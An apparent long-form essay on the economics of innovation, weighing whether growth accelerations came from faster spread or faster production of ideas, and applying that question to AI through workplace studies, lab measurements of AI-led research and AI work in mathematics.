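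Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so there had been hardly any lasting gain in productivity over three centuries. During the seventeenth century, wages became higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict.

The date of this change is fairly robust, but its size depends on the model:

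| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600–1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

*Average productivity growth per decade*

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Before steam power, England got most of its energy from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land. By 1850 coal supplied about 92 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales. Their preferred version counts this reduced dependence on land as a change in the structure of the economy and excludes it from productivity growth. But the steam engine was itself an innovation, so the 16 per cent figure is probably more relevant than the 5 per cent to whether innovations spread faster or were produced faster.

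The starting date of 1600 is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 60 per cent probability that growth picked up before 1640 and a 73 per cent probability that it did so before 1680. The model assumes the later break, in 1810, so the study can't show exactly when growth became faster still. The model also assumes that employers paid workers what their labour was worth. If workers were gradually gaining the power to bargain for better pay, some of the apparent rise in productivity would be a rise in their share of output.

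The simplest population account doesn't easily explain why growth started when it did. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, and so presumably about as many potential inventors, but productivity was growing only at the later date. Kremer's defenders can reasonably reply that English people also used ideas from elsewhere, so the relevant population was the whole connected Old World, but this makes contact between countries part of the explanation.

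It is doubtful whether England had entered a new growth mode by 1600. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity rises by only about half in two centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that growth of 3 per cent a decade could eventually double wages, even while a growing population held them down. They suggest that such modest growth could explain earlier golden ages that did not last, such as those of Song China and Holland. England's growth might have faded too. A theory of the industrial revolution therefore has to explain both why productivity began to grow around 1600 and why it grew much faster in the nineteenth century.

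### Printing

Printing is the obvious candidate for the earlier change. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. If cheaper communication raises growth, the places that had presses should show some sign of it.

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for this sign in the growth of European cities. He used population because there are few wage figures for individual cities and cities grew mainly by attracting migrants, who went where there was work. He compared cities that had printing presses by 1500 with others, allowing for differences in size, country, universities, ports, rivers and political institutions.

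Cities that had printing presses by 1500 had not grown statistically significantly faster than other cities over the previous century. Over the next century, they grew about 21 per cent larger than otherwise similar cities. Their advantage reached about 30 per cent by 1700 and 35 per cent by 1800, so well over half of the gain came in the first hundred years. This looks more like a one-time increase in city size than a permanent increase in the growth rate. But other cities acquired presses after 1500, so the gap between early and late adopters would have stopped widening even if printing had permanently raised growth everywhere.

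Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar tested for this using cities' distance from Mainz. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and the first known published instructions appeared only in 1540. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices, and they set out from Mainz to look for customers and backers, so cities nearby were more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with city growth before printing, but cities nearer to it grew faster afterwards.

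When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption predicted by a city's distance from Mainz, the estimated effect of a press on a city's growth rose to 78 per cent over the sixteenth century. He found no significant effect when he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. This makes it more likely that printing caused cities to grow, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to more than a tripling of a city's relative size.

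The gains were concentrated in ports. Among the 45 ports with continuous records, those with early presses grew about four times as large in the sixteenth century as one would expect from the others. The effect in inland cities was small and statistically unclear. Dittmar thinks merchants benefited most because printers sold them arithmetic textbooks, guides to bookkeeping and tables for calculating interest and tariffs. Merchants could learn these methods from books, but industrial techniques, including printing itself, still spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Printing may therefore have done a lot for trade but much less for the techniques that later made industry productive.

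City growth also doesn't prove that the whole economy grew, because a printing city could have grown by drawing workers from its neighbours while total output stayed the same. Dittmar gives some evidence against this, but he acknowledges that economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per head across whole economies. He compares printing with computers, whose effect on productivity economists could not find until the mid-1990s.

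English productivity growth began about 150 years after Gutenberg's press and sped up about 350 years after it, in the nineteenth century. The delay makes it harder to credit printing with that growth, and so does geography. By 1500 there had been presses in 56 Italian cities, 40 German ones and 39 French ones, but in only three English ones. If access to printing had decided which country industrialised first, it probably would not have been England. A count of cities is a crude measure, though, since one press in London could reach many readers, and literacy in England rose considerably over the next two centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing and literacy among the plausible causes of the change around 1600, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the growth of overseas trade, but they do not test which of these mattered.

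### Societies and apprentices

Hanson's explanation of industry relies more on networks of specialists than on printing. The nearest thing to a test is *Flow of Ideas* (Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick, 2025), which studies economic societies in Germany. These societies emerged in the late eighteenth century to help people obtain and use new knowledge. The paper compares the locations of about 3,300 members with those of later inventors. Regions with more members were more innovative in the late nineteenth century, with more valuable patents, more exhibitors at world's fairs and more highly skilled mechanical workers.

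These societies are close to what Hanson describes, and a relationship that lasted about a century suggests that such networks had more than a brief effect. However, large societies may have formed where people were already more educated or enterprising. The outcomes also mostly measure invention and skill, so the study supports the claim that sharing helps people produce innovations, but it doesn't show that existing techniques reached more users.

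The dates fit only part of Hanson's account. The societies came too late to explain why English productivity began to grow around 1600, though British networks of the same period could have contributed to the faster growth later. A Society of Arts began encouraging inventors in London in 1754, and the Lunar Society of Birmingham began meeting in the 1760s. Koschnick finds that fellows of the Royal Society and members of the Society of Arts were more likely to draw on work from other fields. Voth finds it less clear that the scientific lectures and clubs of the time affected industry, since many offered popular entertainment on subjects with little practical use, such as electricity.

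Much of a craftsman's skill is tacit, meaning that he can show it more easily than he can write it down. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) models an economy in which the old pass such skills to the young, and growth depends on who learns from whom. Where knowledge stays within families or clans, a young person has few people to learn from. Guilds gave apprentices access to masters outside the family, and journeymen, who had finished their training, could learn from others as well.

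For example, if three weavers make 90, 100 and 130 yards of cloth a month, sons who learn only from their fathers will average about 107 yards. If the sons instead spend time in all three workshops and copy the best methods, they could all make 130. De la Croix and colleagues argue that medieval European institutions that allowed this kind of learning can explain why Europe gradually pulled ahead of regions that relied on extended families and clans.

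Apprenticeship probably supports the spread view better than printing does, because it covers the kind of knowledge that industry needed. But England had guilds and apprentices throughout the centuries in which Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth, so apprenticeship can't explain why growth began around 1600 unless something else changed at about that time. It may have prepared people to take advantage of later inventions, and it could explain why Europe had more skilled craftsmen than other regions.

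### From the telegraph to the internet

If better communication caused earlier accelerations, growth should have accelerated several more times in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The telegraph carried messages across continents in minutes. Telephones let people discuss problems at a distance, radio reached millions of listeners at once, and the internet made copying text almost free.

The economist Claudia Steinwender measured one effect of the telegraph in *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018). Engineers completed the first lasting transatlantic cable in July 1866, after several failures. It cut the time for news of Liverpool cotton prices to reach New York from about ten days by steamship to about one. The date depended on when the cable worked, so changes in the cotton market are unlikely to have determined it. Steinwender found that the average price difference between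 the two ports fell by about a third, and that American exporters responded better to British demand. She estimated the gain at about 8 per cent of the annual value of the exports.

An 8 per cent gain from faster news is impressive, but it is a one-off. Steinwender studied news about prices, which fits easily into a telegram, unlike instructions for building a loom. Her study is good evidence that communication can make markets work better, but only indirect evidence about how fast techniques spread.

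In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how 15 technologies spread across 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, as one would expect if communication and trade were speeding up diffusion.

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people use it. Two countries might both get their first telephones in 1890, yet a century later one might have 50 telephones for every 100 people and the other only two. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in how intensively people used the technologies widened. Slower arrival explains much of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century,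 and less intensive use explains more of it in the twentieth. Even people who knew about a machine evidently went without it if they could not afford it, repair it or get electricity for it.

Falling adoption lags should have raised growth only while they were falling, unless they also encouraged invention. No new medium has put income per head in the United States on a permanently much faster path, so there is no sign of a new growth mode at the frontier. American productivity grew faster for about ten years from the mid-1990s, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, but growth then fell back, which again looks like a level effect.

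In Hanson's simple sum of growth curves, industry becomes dominant in 1903. He could cite this date as evidence that innovations spread faster, because telegraphs and railways had connected much of the world by then, and better communication may have helped cause the change. The date supports faster production equally well, because electricity, synthetic chemicals, petrol engines and industrial research laboratories appeared in the same decades. Part of the increase in world growth also came from countries that were catching up.

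### Delays, missing conditions and diminishing returns

Defenders of the spread view can argue that communication takes a long time to affect growth. People had to learn to read before books were much use to them, and readers may have taken several generations to change how they farmed or traded. This could explain the 150 years between Gutenberg and the start of English growth. It is a less convincing explanation for the 350 years between Gutenberg and the faster growth that came later, because where Dittmar could measure an effect of printing, most of it came in the first hundred years.

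Another reply is that printing could not raise growth much until other conditions were in place. Readers could gain little from unreliable science, and they needed craftsmen who could build what the books described, such as Britain's engineers, who became numerous only in the late eighteenth century. This is plausible, but it changes the spread view into the view that spread and production drive each other. If printing raised growth only once people had better knowledge to print and better ways to use it, printing was at most one of several causes.

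The best reply is that later media added less than earlier ones. Suppose a manufacturer takes 40 years to adopt a new technique, and news of it takes two weeks to reach him. Instant news would shorten the delay by about 0.1 per cent, because he spends most of the 40 years raising money, training workers and adapting the technique to local conditions. A medieval craftsman might never have heard of the technique, but by the time the telegraph arrived, slow news may no longer have been the bottleneck.

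This reply makes the spread view consistent with the fact that the telegraph and the internet didn't start a new growth mode, but it also narrows the theory. It implies that faster messages aren't enough, and that a further acceleration would require something that also makes techniques easier to learn, adapt and pay for. Another possibility is that inventions became harder to find in the twentieth century and better communication kept growth from slowing. That may be true, but communication would then have maintained a growth mode without starting a new one.

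### What the dates favour in each transition

The dates do not fit the claim that faster spread of innovations was enough by itself to cause the Industrial Revolution. Printing came too early and was more common in countries that industrialised later, while the telegraph and its successors led to no comparable acceleration. Faster spread may, however, have started English productivity growth around 1600. England was then receiving skilled refugees from the continent and trading more overseas, and learning from more advanced neighbours could account for a productivity rise of about 50% over two centuries. There is no direct estimate of how much this learning contributed.

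The view that innovations were produced faster fits the nineteenth century better. Patents and the number of engineers both rose in the decades before 1810, and the feedback between science and technology that Koschnick measured had turned positive by the middle of the eighteenth century. But this view explains less well the growth that began around 1600, well before any of these changes. The view that faster spreading and faster production drove each other can explain both periods. On this view, printing, apprenticeship and trade gave later inventors more to work with. But this is also the most flexible account, so fitting the dates is weaker evidence for it than it would be for a stricter theory.

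The dates are little help in explaining the two earlier transitions. Faithful copying remains a good explanation of the first acceleration because early humans could lose skills so easily, even though nobody can show that copying improved just before growth sped up. Hanson's explanation of the second, trade in seeds and animals, is less secure.

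## The case that AI mainly spreads what is already known

The telegraph and the internet carried news of new techniques quickly but did much less to help people learn, adapt or pay for them. AI could help with the learning and adapting, because a farmer or mechanic can describe a particular problem and get immediate advice. If this is AI's main effect on growth, AI belongs with language, printing and the scientific journal as a way of spreading knowledge. On Hanson's reading of history, it would be the kind of change that starts a new growth mode.

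### Large models as a cultural technology

Many current AI systems are built on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to generate more. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models are comparable to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of the models as minds. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on millions of earlier letter writers, and on the people whom AI companies pay to rate a model's answers.

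Farrell and colleagues also compare the models with markets and bureaucracies. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of growers and millers know about harvests and demand. The price leaves out most of the details, but a baker can respond to it without knowing any of them. A language model is a similarly incomplete summary of what people have written. Unlike a library catalogue, it can also reorganise the material, for example by turning a technical paper into plain instructions.

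AI could be better than print at spreading techniques because it can respond to a user's specific questions. A book could not have answered a Norfolk farmer's questions about a particular field. A model that explains and adapts what specialists have written lowers what Mokyr calls access costs, including for people who would never have found the right specialist.

AI can be a cultural technology and still have large effects. Farrell and colleagues note that print and markets were central to the social transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that science depended on coffee houses, fast mail and journals. They think large models could help scientists find unexpected connections between fields, so their view allows AI to help people produce innovations through recombination. They deny that making current models larger will turn them into agents that investigate the world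 for themselves. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) restates the argument and describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution", which sounds more like a continuation of the industrial growth mode than the start of a new one.

### Imitation and innovation in children and models

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues tried to test where the limit lies. They use "imitation" for applying and generalising what people already know, and "innovation" for going well beyond it, often through contact with a changing world. For example, someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf is still imitating when they infer that a longer ladder will reach a higher one.

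Researchers gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models a series of problems. In one, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace. In a comparison task, they only had to say which object went best with a compass.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the object that solves the problem |
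|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) | 60% | 9% |

The models did worse than people on the second task, as Yiu and colleagues had predicted. But these results are now out of date, and even at the time they were weak evidence of a lasting limit. OpenAI released the two models in the table within about four months of each other, and from the first to the second the score rose from well below chance to within ten percentage points of the children's.

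Another task tests whether a learner can discover how something works. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. Sometimes any one of the right blocks is enough, and sometimes the machine needs a combination. Because the machine and its name are new, nobody can solve the task by remembering what others have said. Four-year-olds worked it out by experimenting. In an earlier version of their paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu and colleagues reported that the language models of the time struggled even when given written descriptions of the tests the children had run.

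Newer models do much better. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested adults and six models on a similar machine with four objects, letting them choose their own tests. There were two possible rules, which made 32 possible explanations. When the machine needed two objects together, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, and 34 of 51 adults did so. The other models succeeded in between 1 and 15 of 24 trials on this harder rule. When either object was enough, GPT-5 succeeded in every trial, and 48 of 51 adults succeeded.

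Samiei and colleagues stress that the best human participants still explored more efficiently. On the harder rule, six top-performing adults needed 8.5 tests on average, while GPT-5 needed about 10 in the trials it solved. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5 because it sets the model's ordinary performance against that of a few selected people, and the average successful adult needed about 11 tests. Developers have also released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

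*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, language-model agents could infer the easier rule but failed on the harder one, much as adults tend to but young children do not. The models may have absorbed adults' assumptions from adults' writing. GPT-5's success suggests that models can overcome any such assumptions.

Under the harder rule, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for adults who only watched somebody else's tests. Learning from text is more like watching, which may limit what a model can learn from reading alone. But a model that can operate a machine or run a program can run its own tests, as GPT-5 did here. Developers also train models on mathematical and programming problems by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and this can teach a model something that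 no person wrote down.

Imitation and innovation are therefore different ways of getting information, and a system that began with one can later use the other. Farrell and colleagues accepted this in principle, but wrote in 2025 that all such systems were still very far from human abilities. Results from puzzles with four objects do not refute that claim, since finding a hidden rule in a game is much easier than discovering a useful technique. But AI systems have since produced some original results, so it is no longer plausible that they can only spread what people already know. The claim that they mainly do so is easier to defend, and the best evidence for it comes from workplaces.

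### Passing on the methods of the best workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The developer trained it on past conversations with known outcomes and gave extra weight to those by the best agents.

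Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the most skilled gained almost nothing and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, because the best agents already knew them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones.

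New agents took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5 resolved problems an hour without the assistant, but only two months with it. Before the assistant, a manager coached each agent once a week and could review only a few conversations. Managers often just told agents to work faster without explaining how, whereas the assistant made specific suggestions during the conversation. Spreading news faster could not have shortened this kind of delay, because the agents' difficulty was learning the job.

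The agents kept some of the skill. When technical faults shut the assistant down, agents who had used it for several months still finished conversations faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. Faults were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. Managers also chose when most agents got access, which could have biased the main results, although a small randomised pilot found results in the same direction.

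A larger randomised experiment partly confirms these findings. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 recently hired agents who handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had access to an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8 per cent and the length of the conversation by 1 per cent. Customers' average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These are the effects of having access, although agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of conversations.

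The weakest agents again gained most. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.8 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and lowered them by 0.3 points among the top fifth. The top agents' customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. Ni and colleagues doubt that the top agents relied on the assistant too much, since they used it less than others did. The researchers think it disrupted how top agents divided their attention between several customers, since these agents spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly.

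Across all agents, the assistant did not change how many customers returned with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determined which solutions an agent could offer, and those rules did not change. Better ways of talking to customers spread, but an agent who had learned to diagnose a problem faster could still offer only the same solutions. Similar limits probably apply in many organisations, where a worker may know a better method but lack permission to use it.

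Both studies measure how AI spreads existing knowledge, since they track workers' performance after they got an assistant. Neither shows how large the gain would be across an economy. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in 2024, in which users of AI chatbots reported saving only about 2.8 per cent of their working hours. Most of those users presumably had general-purpose chatbots rather than assistants trained on their best colleagues' work, and the models were older than today's. Even so, the figure is a reason not to assume that every job would gain as much as customer support did.

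### Copying a skill without teaching it

People in the workplace studies still had to learn, but skills can also be copied from one AI system to another, which could be much faster. If each human expert can train one other person every five years, the number of experts doubles in that time, and one expert becomes a thousand in about 50 years. A developer who has trained a model in the same skill can run a thousand copies as soon as enough computers are available. The training may be expensive, but the developer pays for it only once.

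A trained model can embody an innovation and is as easy to reproduce as a seed, unlike Watt's engine. It can also give advice, which a seed cannot. It could tell a farmer when to sow clover and what to plant after it, if somebody had already worked this out for similar land.

Hanson suggested in *A History Of Foom* that brain emulations would make mental innovations easier to share, because people could copy a whole mind instead of teaching another one. He later doubted that an emulation economy would owe its growth mainly to better sharing. The two views are compatible because a copied mind is also an extra worker. An economy that can make workers as fast as it makes machines could grow quickly even if innovations spread no faster than before.

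In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the idea to firms run entirely by future AI systems that can do almost any human job. Such a firm could copy its best engineer a million times, including judgement the engineer could not put into words, and it could also copy a whole team that works well together. A central model would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned from customers or experiments, so each copy's lessons would soon be available to all. Patel is only 25 per cent confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

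Companies can already copy AI models, although the copies have only the abilities of current models. They can also train smaller models to reproduce some of a larger model's skills. Pooling what the copies learn is much less advanced. Copies can exchange messages and keep shared notes, but they don't generally absorb one another's experience as they work. Instead, developers train the next version on records of past work, as the developer of the customer-support assistant did with top agents' conversations.

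Pooling could also slow the spread of know-how between firms while speeding it up within them. Many crafts once spread when skilled workers moved, but an AI worker doesn't leave for a competitor. Patel points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but cannot get Tesla's self-driving software, or the driving records that trained it, without stealing them. He therefore expects intellectual property to become more valuable. If he is right, how fast AI spreads innovations through the economy will depend on whether the owners of trained models sell access to them.

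### Know-how that nobody recorded

AI can pass on a skill only if it has some way to learn it, and customer support makes this unusually easy. The work consists of written conversations, and the company keeps them and can tell which ones ended well. This let the assistant learn some tacit skills, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. Good agents might have struggled to state rules for these skills, but their conversations were full of examples.

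The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it saved the most time on moderately rare problems, about 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common problems and 11 per cent on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest. Moderately rare problems were ones that an individual agent seldom met but the company as a whole had often solved.

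Much practical skill is never recorded. Nobody wrote down everything Watt's workmen knew about fitting a piston, and a model trained on surviving documents could not recover it. Firms can reduce this problem by recording more of what people do, as Tesla does with driving. But a record of movements may omit what a craftsman feels with his hands, and workers may not want to help an employer copy their skills. Missing records are likely to limit AI longest in jobs where people work with materials and every site is different.

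### A gain that may come only once

The larger problem for the spread view is that catching up with the best known methods may raise output once without making it grow faster in the long run. In a study of customer support, most of the gain appeared in the first month. It grew slightly in the second month and then stayed about the same until the study ended. If the best agents resolve three problems an hour and the average agent resolves two, teaching everyone the best agents' methods can raise output by at most half.

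The same limit applies to a whole economy. In the earlier example, where practice was 20 years behind the frontier, removing the whole lag raised output by only about half. Poor countries are further behind, so the gain in world output could be greater. But AI advice cannot directly supply the money, electricity or spare parts that many people there also lack.

Using AI to spread existing knowledge could raise the growth rate if it also helped people produce innovations. Patel suggests that top achievers in many fields are getting older because it takes longer to learn what others have already discovered. Suppose a scientist has a 40-year career and spends the first 15 years reaching the frontier. If AI cut this to 10 years, the scientist would have 30 years for original work instead of 25, an increase of 20 per cent. This would help, but it is far too small by itself to make growth many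 times faster. AI could add more by helping people choose which combinations of ideas to test, but it would then be directly helping to produce innovations.

AI could also slow the production of innovations. Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be more accurate in common situations than in rare or new ones, and worry that they could make culture more uniform. As in Derex and Boyd's experiment, people who all follow the same good advice may never develop different techniques that they could later combine. Farrell and colleagues suggest having several models with different perspectives debate one another, which might preserve some variety.

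Innovators also need a reason to keep contributing. A company that distributes information profits from getting it cheaply, but the people who produce it need to be paid. In a study of customer support, the best agents followed more of an AI assistant's suggestions over time, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their work. Because the developer trained later versions on these agents' conversations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions could be worse at solving new problems. They found no such decline, but the study was too short to rule one out.

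## The case that AI mainly produces new innovations

Research needs researchers, who have always been scarce and slow to train, but AI may let people buy research effort in the form of computing power. An AI that could do original research would keep improving on the best known methods, while the benefit of only spreading those methods would shrink as more people adopted them.

### Turning computing power into research effort

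In Kremer's model, more people had more ideas, and the resulting better techniques made it possible to feed more people. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra income no longer led to more inventors. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could restore it. If AI systems could do a researcher's job, a society could reinvest its income in more of them, as it now does with machines. They estimate that if software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the hardware for one such worker would cost about $15,000. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs are very uncertain, but even a figure many times higher would be low compared with the cost of raising and educating a scientist.

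The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). They treat AI as the latest stage in the long process of automating tasks, including the tasks involved in producing ideas. In some versions of the model, automating research permanently raises the growth rate or even makes growth keep accelerating. In others, growth stays modest even though machines do almost everything, because the few remaining tasks are essential and hard to speed up.

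If a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do half of the work instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so research is only twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly, research is ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain comes at the end, when little is left for people to do. Early automation could therefore speed up discovery only modestly, even if full automation would transform it.

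### Ideas that get harder to find

The main reason for doubt is that discoveries seem to need more and more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. Engineers have doubled the density of computer chips about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

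Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the equation that economists use for this, a version of the one Kremer borrowed from Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For A to grow steadily, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives:

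long-run growth rate of A = r × growth rate of I, where r = λ/β

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that r is about 0.32 for the American economy, so research effort has to grow by about 4 per cent a year to keep productivity growing by 1.3 per cent.

A one-off increase in research effort therefore raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, just as a one-off improvement in the spread of innovations does. Suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight, and effort then grows at its old rate. Discoveries come much faster at first, but researchers soon use up the easier ones and growth falls back. Technology ends up about twice as advanced (10^0.32 times) as it would have been.

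Producing innovations faster can raise growth for longer than spreading them faster can, because the lag between the frontier and practice cannot fall below zero, whereas research effort can keep growing as long as people can build more computers and use them better. In a 2001 model that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, Hanson assumed that computing capacity improves by about 40 per cent a year. If research effort grew at that rate and r stayed at 0.32, technology would improve by about 11 per cent a year and double roughly every six and a half years. That would be a new growth mode, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

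The value of r is very uncertain, though. The exponents that Kremer needed to fit the long historical record imply an r of 2, which means a tenfold increase in effort would eventually make technology a hundred times as advanced. Part of the difference arises because Kremer measured effort by counting everyone alive, while Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by researchers' wages, a quantity that has grown much faster than population. Erdil and colleagues add that it is often impossible to find a measure of effort that explains the data significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference. A forecast that holds if r is 0.32 but fails if it is 0.6 is therefore unreliable.

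### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have the best access to AI researchers of this kind and strong reasons to use them, so they are a natural place to look for an effect. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors.

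The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. No measured area had reached AL5.

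Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risk. An error from either source could change the 26 per cent figure considerably, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole rise since February.

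The share of work that AI leads does not measure the rate of discovery. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, 100 days of work would take 74, so research would be about 35 per cent faster. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Anthropic's own judgement is similar. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. About 30,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform that month, and if each had been worth one human researcher, the effect would have been obvious.

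The gap exists partly because people have to check what the agents produce. Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI reports a similar pattern in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour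 tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

Some of the help that OpenAI describes comes from AI spreading existing know-how. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix faulty experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The agents were passing on what somebody at the company already knew. This freed researchers' time, so it may well have led to more discoveries, but it worked in much the same way as the assistant that helped customer-support workers.

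Computing power is another limit. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but the company notes that its researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025. That month OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, to more secure systems. Within a week, the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by running more experiments on other models. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. More AI researchers would propose still more experiments, but would themselves run on some of the same chips.

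Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing to make rapid progress, so public tests of research ability are a useful check. AI systems are now very good at reproducing research, though this is closer to spreading innovations than to producing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

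### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics avoids some of these limits. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. So if AI can produce innovations in any field, it should be able to do so in mathematics.

An early claim that AI had produced new mathematics turned out to be a case of spreading existing results. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who maintains the list of these problems replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and that he had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. The search was still useful, because people who wanted the solutions had not read them.

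A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not where the idea came from. The origin of an idea came into dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on his own solution with a colleague, said they had used OpenAI's models in their work and raised the possibility that OpenAI had borrowed from it. OpenAI denied training its models on his conversations. If the solution is correct and the model reached it without drawing on the two mathematicians' work, AI has extended what is known in mathematics.

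### An enzyme system that somebody may have found first

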